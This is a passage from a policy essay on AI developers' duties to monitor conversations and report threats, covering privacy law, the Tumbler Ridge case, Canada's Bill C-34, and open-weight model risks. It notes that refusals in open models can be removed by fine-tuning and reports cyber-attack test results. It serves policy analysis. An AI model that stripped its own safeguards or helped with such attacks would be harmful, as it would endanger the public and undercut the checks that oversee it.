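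The GDPR also limits when a developer can pass conversations to the police. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Meta, that helping the police detect crime is not in principle a private company's legitimate interest, because it is unrelated to the company's business. The GDPR's preamble is more lenient about individual cases, and a company may also use personal data to protect somebody's life. So a developer can probably monitor its service for its own protection and tell the police about a threat it finds. It would struggle to justify a monitoring system built mainly for the police unless EU law or a member state's law required one, and a Canadian reporting duty would not meet that condition.

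The developer's position also depends on whether it is a controller or a processor under the GDPR. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. A developer is the controller for its own chat product. When a hospital uses the developer's API to summarise patients' letters, the hospital is the controller and the developer is normally its processor.

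If the developer then searches those letters to enforce its usage policy, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose. The GDPR treats a processor that does this as a controller, so the developer would need its own lawful basis for reading about the patients. The developer could reply that monitoring is part of the security the hospital asked for in the contract. Whether that argument would succeed is unsettled and probably depends on the contract's wording. Because developers write most of these contracts, being only a processor is a weaker excuse for not looking than it may seem.

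### Private messages and professional secrets

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, prohibits anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or intercepting a message without the users' consent, with some exceptions. Since late 2020, it has covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies. Some of those apps had been voluntarily scanning for images of child abuse, and the EU had to pass a temporary exception in 2021 to let them continue.

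The directive protects messages between people, so it probably does not cover a conversation between a person and a chatbot. It may well apply when a chatbot works inside a messaging app, for example by summarising a family's group chat. A developer that wanted to search those messages for misuse could not assume that a good purpose would make the search lawful.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly limits disclosure. A provider may read messages stored on its own service, but if it serves the public, it may not knowingly disclose their contents except in listed cases. One exception allows, but does not oblige, a provider to disclose them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

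If a user tells a chatbot that he will attack a colleague tomorrow, the company can call the police without waiting for a warrant. If he has described violent fantasies for months without mentioning a target or a date, the situation is harder to call an emergency. The Act's definition of a government agency covers only American agencies, so a company that wants to warn police abroad may have to go through American authorities or rely on another exception, such as the user's consent.

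Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. The Act applies to services that carry messages and to services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot could belong to the second group, but the Act protects content stored with those services only if the provider has no right to use it for other purposes, and many consumer terms let developers train models on conversations. A court might also decide that the developer is the recipient of the user's messages, and recipients can generally disclose what people send them. In that case, the developer could be more restricted by its privacy policy than by the Act.

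Professional secrecy binds the customer more directly than the developer. German criminal law punishes doctors and lawyers who reveal a client's secrets. It lets them use outside suppliers where necessary, provided they bind the supplier to secrecy. American hospitals need a special contract with any company that handles patient records for them. These rules plainly apply when the supplier is an AI company, but it is unclear whether they allow a developer's staff to read a flagged document for the developer's own purposes. If they don't, the law firm or hospital may have broken its duty by sending the document.

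### Sharing misuse data with competitors

Competition law could limit how developers pool records of banned users, because it forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and AI companies have no general exemption. Developers run little risk in telling each other about a new method of getting round refusals. American competition authorities said in 2014 that they did not expect properly designed exchanges about cyber threats to cause concern. Exchanging customers' names, spending or volumes of use would be riskier, as would agreeing not to serve a particular company.

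A 2006 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is a useful precedent for a shared register of AI misuse. It concerned a register through which Spanish lenders could check whether a borrower had failed to repay others. The court found such registers acceptable in principle if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal who the lenders are, and all lenders have access on equal terms. A register of AI misuse could hide which developer had banned a user and admit small developers. But few companies make the most capable models, so the market might be too concentrated.

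American law also lets banks share suspicions about money laundering with one another and protects them from being sued for doing so. A similar provision for serious AI misuse would remove much of the uncertainty. It would need an appeal process for people listed by mistake.

### What triggers a report

Existing reporting duties differ mainly in how much a company must know, and in whether it has to look.

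| Rule | What triggers a report | Must the company search? |
|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material | No |
| US rules for banks | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect a crime, generally from $5,000 | Yes, through a monitoring programme |
| EU Digital Services Act, for hosting services | Awareness of information suggesting a crime that threatens life or safety | No general duty |

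An American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material. It uses the Stored Communications Act's definition of a provider, so it is unclear here too whether chatbots are covered, although a developer would be reckless to rely on that doubt.

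Legislators had a constitutional reason not to require companies to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If the law required companies to search, a court might treat them as government agents, find that they had needed a warrant, and exclude the evidence. That could make it harder to convict the people the requirement was meant to catch.

Banks face stricter rules. They must identify their customers, monitor transactions and file a suspicious-activity report, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompt it. They may not tell the customer about the report, and the customer generally cannot sue them over it. Because the duty to report covers what a bank has reason to suspect, a bank cannot avoid it by not reading its records. But a missed report can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary one does the bank very little harm,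 so banks have good reason to report when in doubt.

AI developers could copy the banks' procedures more easily than their tolerance of false alarms. A mistaken report about a payment usually sits in a government database, but one about a planned shooting may bring armed officers to somebody's home.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a duty to report threats of violence. It applies to hosting services, which store information at users' request, but whether a chatbot counts as one when it holds a private conversation is unsettled. If it does, a developer that learns of a likely murder in the EU must promptly inform the authorities there.

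### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described gun violence scenarios, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of imminent risk and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

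O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for referral. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that OpenAI defended the high threshold by arguing that broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

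The teenager opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the system missed this one.

On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. Another 27 people were hurt. OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and passed it to the police.

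O'Leary's letter also said that OpenAI had revised its threshold for referring a case. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

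O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so some of the revision may have come before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, but O'Leary does not mention such a review.

OpenAI had the content of the conversations, and its own staff had understood it as a possible threat, so the argument that developers cannot see how people use their models does not help the company much here. However, OpenAI had no way to recognise the same person on a second account, and it could not be certain what that person would do. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what the police could lawfully have done with it eight months earlier.

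### Lawsuits and Anthropic's referrals

The mother of a badly injured 12-year-old sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. She alleges that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, which is a different accusation from failing to report it. Other families and victims sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, alleging that the company negligently failed to tell the police. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits around the beginning of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

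On 18 September OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that courts in British Columbia are "best suited" to questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun rules. Three days later the province itself was suing in California, according to *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Blake, 2026). OpenAI's motions concern where the cases should be heard, so a ruling on them might not settle whether the company had a duty to call the police.

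In August 2026 Anthropic also told the San Francisco police about a user whose conversations allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle. He told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera feature. Anthropic may well have been right to report him, since it could not tell whether he was joking. But a company probably finds it easier to report a threat against its own chief executive than one against strangers.

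Another referral led to an arrest in Florida. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a woman who allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony in Florida. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary". The referral may have saved lives if she meant to carry out the plan, but if she didn't, she faces prosecution for something she thought nobody would read.

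### What Canada and Florida propose

When the attack happened, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers large chatbot services as well as social media. As introduced, the bill would not require companies to report threats, but it would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person.

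Chatbot operators would also have to publish a safety plan that describes the criteria, "if any", they use to decide whether to inform the police, and states how many times they did so and which forces they told. The circumstances of each case would go to the regulator but not to the public. A company with no criteria could apparently comply, though its customers and the regulator would notice that it had none. The published totals would still be an improvement, since developers now choose which cases to disclose.

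If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt somebody, the chatbot must also immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. In an Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a campaign group that opposes the bill, argues that companies will have to monitor everything to comply.

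Neilson is right that a chatbot cannot react to a threat without some check on every message, but it can make that check without storing the conversation or showing it to staff. The bill says operators need not proactively search for "harmful content", but that term covers listed categories such as incitement to violence and may not include a private confession. The bill requires the chatbot to direct the user to help, and the user decides whether to make contact. Neilson instead describes this as a duty to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police.

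Neilson's worry about incentives is stronger. Penalties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and he expects companies to send doubtful cases to the police to be safe. The bill does not penalise a company merely for having no referral criteria, but a cautious company may treat the regulator's guidelines as rules. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on the bill and constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among those the bill engages.

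The bill was still in committee on 5 December 2026. One day of public testimony remained, and members were due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The guidelines on informing the police could take much longer, because the Commission does not exist yet. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) quotes an opposition member who cited government estimates that it would be 12 to 18 months or more before the Commission could issue guidance.

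British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill in June but thought it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that month that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

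Florida's attorney general has concentrated on punishment. In April the state was conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, where ChatGPT had allegedly advised the gunman. By September the attorney general was pushing for a law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity", according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal mainly addresses what a chatbot does for a criminal, so a company could comply by making its model refuse such requests, without telling the police who made them.

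### How many people to report

The case for reporting more is easy to understand after Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died after the company did not follow its employees' advice to call the police. The police may be able to take away a gun or arrange treatment, which a developer cannot do.

Setting a threshold for reporting is difficult because very few of the many people who write about violence commit it. Suppose a developer's staff review 5,000 accounts a year in which users describe violence, and five of those users will later attack somebody. Under a strict threshold, the developer refers 100 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser one, it refers 2,000, including four. The developer then reports three more attackers, but also 1,897 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 630 for each extra attacker.

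These numbers are invented. Preventing three shootings might well justify 1,897 polite phone calls, but it would be a poor reason for 1,897 armed raids. So the right threshold depends on what the police do with a report, which the developer does not control. Police also have limited time, and a force that receives 20 times as many reports may examine each one less carefully.

Better judgement would help more than a lower threshold for reporting. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation, such as a novelist working out a murder plot, from one likely to lead to harm. A human reviewer can often recognise a novel from the rest of the conversation, but jokes and diaries are harder to recognise. The police may also visit an account holder when somebody else using the account typed the threat.

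Reporting can also discourage people from speaking. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because he can't face telling a doctor. If he expects the police to come, he may tell nobody, and then neither the chatbot nor its developer can steer him towards help. How many people would react this way is hard to measure. The effect would be uneven, since people with bad experiences of the police have more reason to keep quiet.

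A developer has options between doing nothing and calling the police. It can interrupt the conversation and offer a crisis line, as Bill C-34 would require, or ask a clinician to review the case, as OpenAI now does. For suicidal users who threaten nobody else, a crisis service is usually a better first step than the police. Police referral makes most sense when a user has both expressed an intention and taken a practical step towards carrying it out. OpenAI's old criteria seem to have required a date and a named victim, which is too strict because people planning an attack have no reason to tell a chatbot everything.

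### The reward for looking less

The lawsuits against OpenAI rely heavily on what the company found when it scanned conversations for violence. If it had never scanned them, the families could not accuse it of ignoring its own reviewers. A law that makes companies liable only for what they actually know can therefore give them an incentive to know less.

Suppose 50 of a developer's users will each cause a harm for which a court could award $2 million. Monitoring costs the developer $10 million a year and lets it stop 40 of them, but staff see the other ten and misjudge them. If liability depends on actual knowledge, the developer pays $20 million for those ten, for a total of $30 million including monitoring. A competitor that has 50 such users but doesn't monitor them pays nothing, and all 50 cause harm.

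If the law also covers harms that reasonable monitoring would have revealed, monitoring becomes the cheaper choice. The competitor then owes $100 million, while the developer that monitors still owes at most $30 million, and less if its ten mistakes were reasonable.

Companies have other reasons to look for misuse. OpenAI was scanning for violence when no Canadian law required it to, and undetected misuse can lose a developer money and damage its reputation. But those reasons are weakest when misuse harms strangers without attracting attention. A developer could also respond to the lawsuits by having software ban accounts without human review. This would reduce the number of internal debates that could embarrass the company, but it would also leave fewer people in a position to call the police.

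Courts have a partial remedy in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in a 2011 patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer would probably meet this test if another company warned it that an account was planning an attack and it then switched off that account's logs. A developer that offers zero data retention to every bank would not meet it, because it suspects no particular customer and has an honest reason for keeping nothing. So the doctrine would cover the worst conduct without changing how most services are designed.

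A duty to inspect would change more. Legislators could require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting a few serious dangers, as the EU does for sellers of explosives precursors, and judge them by those procedures rather than by each case they miss. A developer could meet this duty for zero-retention customers by running automated checks as it processes their requests, which would intrude less than storing transcripts. The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far". American courts might agree if the results went straight to the police, for the same reason that the law on child abuse material does not require companies to search for it.

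Legislators could reduce this problem by separating the duty to look from the duty to report. The duty to look could require only that the developer protect people, by refusing requests, interrupting conversations or banning users. The duty to report could apply to the few cases in which a trained reviewer concludes that somebody's life is in danger. An American court might still object, but a rule that sent every flag to the police would be more like a search on the government's behalf.

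A narrower option is to protect companies that monitor use. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services do not lose their legal protection merely because they search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using the fact that a developer monitors as evidence against it, while leaving the developer answerable for what it did with the results. The rule should not excuse a company that ignores a clear warning, because the company would then be protected for monitoring that helps no one else.

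A duty can also be based on foreseeability. Allie Maloney, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), proposes requiring chatbot companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to children, test for them and publish the results. A company could not avoid this duty by not reading conversations, because the duty begins before any take place. But the rule would not establish when to call the police about a particular user, and someone would still have to read conversations to decide that.

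## Models that run outside the developer's reach

Developers have no conversations to read or report when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. The argument that developers cannot see how people use their models is therefore strongest for open-weight models. That argument doesn't cover what a developer did before publishing the weights, and other companies may see some of what happens afterwards.

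### What ends with a download

A developer that learns of a dangerous weakness in a model it hosts can fix it for every customer at once, or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can still release a safer version, but anyone who wants to exploit the weakness will keep the old one.

They can also alter it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that people can fine-tune a published model to override its refusals with little effort or expense. Some do so by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own harmless purposes may weaken the refusals, and standard tests often fail to pick this up. People who want an unrestricted model don't even have to make one. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight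 models ever be safe?*

### Isolated installations and the Pentagon

A developer sees just as little of a model on a customer's isolated network but has more influence there. It knows who the customer is, and the contract can forbid the customer to copy or modify the model. The developer can also refuse to supply the next version, which is a serious threat because models improve so quickly that the customer will probably want it.

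The Pentagon tested the limits of such influence in early 2026, when it wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court.

The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life. Both arguments have force, because a general can't rely on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation, but "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law is out of date.

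OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It announced similar red lines and also restricted where its models would run. OpenAI said the Pentagon would use them only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also said it would run its own safety checks and involve some of its security-cleared staff.

When a model runs on an isolated network, the developer depends on the customer to report its own breaches of a red line. If the model runs only in the cloud, the developer has some chance of noticing a breach and can still change or withdraw the model. For the armed forces, however, cloud-only deployment is risky because connections fail in combat and the supplier can switch the model off.

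Even when a model runs in the cloud, its developer may not understand the requests it sees. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites investigations into an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The investigations reported that a military intelligence system called Maven had incorporated a language model for searching and summarising reports. It is unclear how much the model was used. If officers used it to prepare a strike, a developer monitoring the traffic might have seen only requests to summarise documents.

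### Testing the version a misuser would make

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights needs to test both the version it will publish and the modified versions a determined misuser could make. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be very good at helping once someone removes the refusals.

OpenAI delayed the 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, and fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI released it after concluding that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, so OpenAI was right to test how dangerous such versions could be.

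Comparing a model with existing ones is a sensible way to estimate how much harm one release adds, but it works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If each of ten successive releases is 10% more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Some developers also publish no such comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

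Governments can do the testing too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, evaluated the model jointly and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking.

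Kimi K3 was only moderately good at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended companies if somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network. On a harder test of 41 tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target system, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

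Such tests can influence a release only if they finish before it. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the American institute, completed its assessment of the model on 8 July. Defenders could still learn from the assessment, but Z.ai could no longer act on it for that model.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

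Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained without the removal. Each version had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. It received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of its choice. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

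Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect is small compared with the model's improvement over Kimi K3. Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57 points, and filtering reduced that gain by about a sixth. Most of the skill presumably comes from programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. An attacker is also not limited to three attempts.

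Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company kept K3.1 Pro's cyber capability below that of closed models that had been public for at least three months. The reasoning is that defenders have already had time to use those models to find and fix flaws. But the developer of a closed model can monitor its use and update its refusals, so an attacker may gain more from a slightly weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

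Still, Moonshot identified a kind of misuse, reduced the model's ability to help with it and measured the reduction, without observing any users of the published weights. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. This would be reasonable, because a developer that filters its data needs to know whether the filtering worked.

### How well filtering and safeguards survive

Unlike refusal training, filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning dangerous material at all. It should therefore be harder to undo, and for some kinds of knowledge it seems to be. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained small models on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. The models remained poor at the subject even after extensive further training on such text, and their other abilities did not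 suffer. However, they could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

Filtering therefore suits dangerous knowledge that is specialised and hard to find. It is less effective against hacking, as Moonshot's figures show, because a good programmer can work out much of what the filter removed. Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge after training or to make a model resist modification. Critics object that these methods damage useful abilities or are too easy to get round. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss the methods, and want companies that publish weights to invest more in improving these techniques.

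A published model can become more dangerous even if nobody changes its safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers can increase risk by improving a model's capabilities for legitimate reasons. For example, connecting a model to better tools for analysing software might also make it better at hacking. A test before release measures what people can do with the model at the time, so a developer should leave some margin for what people will learn to do later.

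### Staged release and licences

A developer can delay publishing weights while it watches how people use the model on its own servers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities. In August 2026 it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders could look for flaws before attackers had the same tool. But Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That was 11 days after the Axios report, and many organisations take longer to install a security update.

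Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro on its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the hosted model, promised the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. A fixed date makes it awkward for a developer to act on what it learns from the hosted service. It would learn more if it waited to publish the weights until outsiders had tested the model and the first few weeks of misuse had passed. The most dangerous models might only ever be released to a group of verified users, though any one of those users could leak a perfect copy.

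Licences are a weaker control, because a developer has to discover a breach, identify who committed it and find a court that can act on it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used its models for military purposes anyway. Many licences also serve mainly commercial purposes. Apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion, GLM-5.3's licence closely follows the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 came with a more restrictive licence.

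A licence aimed at companies that sell access to the model could do more. It could require them to check for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules. The developer could enforce these terms much more easily against such a company than against an anonymous downloader, because the company can be identified and located and has a business to lose.

### Who else can see

Most people cannot run the largest open models at home. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most users will therefore need somebody else's computers, and the owners can see things the developer can't.

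| Who might observe | Identity | Content of requests | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | The account, if downloading requires one | None | New downloads from that site |
| Company serving the model | Paying customer | Yes, as requests arrive | Individual requests or customers |
| Cloud company renting out machines | Paying customer | Not normally | The customer's machines |
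| Nobody (user's own hardware) | None | None | Nothing |

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can see which models people upload, including versions with the safeguards removed. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, notes that these sites control what they display about a model's origin, which security checks they run on files and who may download the files. The sites don't see what happens on a user's machine, and the user can pass the file on without using the site.

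A company that serves an open model through an API is in much the same position as a developer that runs its own model. It could use similar classifiers and face similar problems with false alarms. But customers who dislike monitoring can choose a competitor that offers the same model with less of it. A developer with a closed model is under less pressure to reduce monitoring, because nobody else can sell that model without the developer's permission.

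These observers are little help against the man who wanted forty scam emails, because a small model on his laptop can write them. They matter most for misuse that needs a very large model, such as a difficult cyberattack.

### Checking who rents computing power

Cloud companies could also be required to know who is renting large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government impose this requirement, an idea borrowed from banking. Once a customer's use passed a threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer's identity, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

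The companies already have the figures they would need, because they bill by the chip-hour. A customer who rents 1,000 chips from a company for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. The company can calculate this without looking at the customer's data or knowing what the program does. It can also cut the customer off, which a chip exporter can't do after shipping the chips. A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work between several companies, so Egan and Heim wanted the companies to cooperate.

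The proposal covered the training of new models and left their later use for future work. Billing data would be much less informative about later use. Running a downloaded model on 32 rented chips for a day uses 768 chip-hours, about a thousandth of the training job above. A threshold low enough to catch that would also catch a great many ordinary businesses, and a hospital's bill would look the same as a criminal's. Removing a model's refusals also takes little computing power. Identity records would still help investigators find out who was paying for a rented machine once they had traced an attack to it.

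In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI a year later. The reporting requirement was based on that order, and the identity checks on an earlier one from 2021.

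### The 2026 argument over restricting open models

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Technology companies responded with an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open models let start-ups, universities and hospitals use AI without paying the highest prices for every task. They also argued that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices.

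The signatories acknowledged that the original developer loses control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that openness also improves safety, because outsiders can examine an open model and find faults they could not detect in a closed one, and because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's position was not entirely consistent. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as being on the same side. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near state-of-the-art hacking skills would probably worsen the threat significantly.

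Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposed a ban, arguing that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and tighter controls on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, since in biology an attacker might quickly weaponise a virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

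Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are weak evidence of who is right. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. Open models do take business from Anthropic, but many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that become more valuable when models are cheap.

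Mandatory testing is of little use unless failing has consequences. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the American government's voluntary review programme for apparently excluding open models. He would ban dangerous models that fail, and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. Opponents reply that copies would spread abroad within minutes and only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and notes that many countries have banned guns with good results.

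The comparison is fairly persuasive for a model that needs a rack of expensive chips, because few criminals own one, but much less so for a model that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy also argues that people can strip the safeguards from closed models, so the possibility is no reason to exempt open ones. That is true but incomplete, because the developer of a closed model has a chance to catch them doing it.

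Foreign supply is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models, because Chinese companies dominate them. If an American rule bound only American developers, the same capabilities could still become available from abroad a little later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed on hacking tests about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, depending on the type of test. Blocking one release might therefore give defenders only a few more months, unless China imposed limits too. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reports.

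The dri.es essay, which supports open weights, would let a government block a release only if publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would. This is a good test for a ban, but it is too strict for lesser duties, since a developer can test its model, filter the training data and delay publication long before anyone can prove that a catastrophe is likely.

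## Legal accountability without observation

A court can decide whether a ladder maker is responsible for an injury even if the company never saw anyone use the ladder. The judge asks how the company designed and tested the ladder, what its label warned against, and whether people often stand on the top step. Regulators and courts can ask an AI developer similar questions, even if it has published its model's weights. But most of the relevant rules are new, and judges have applied few of them to AI.

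### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

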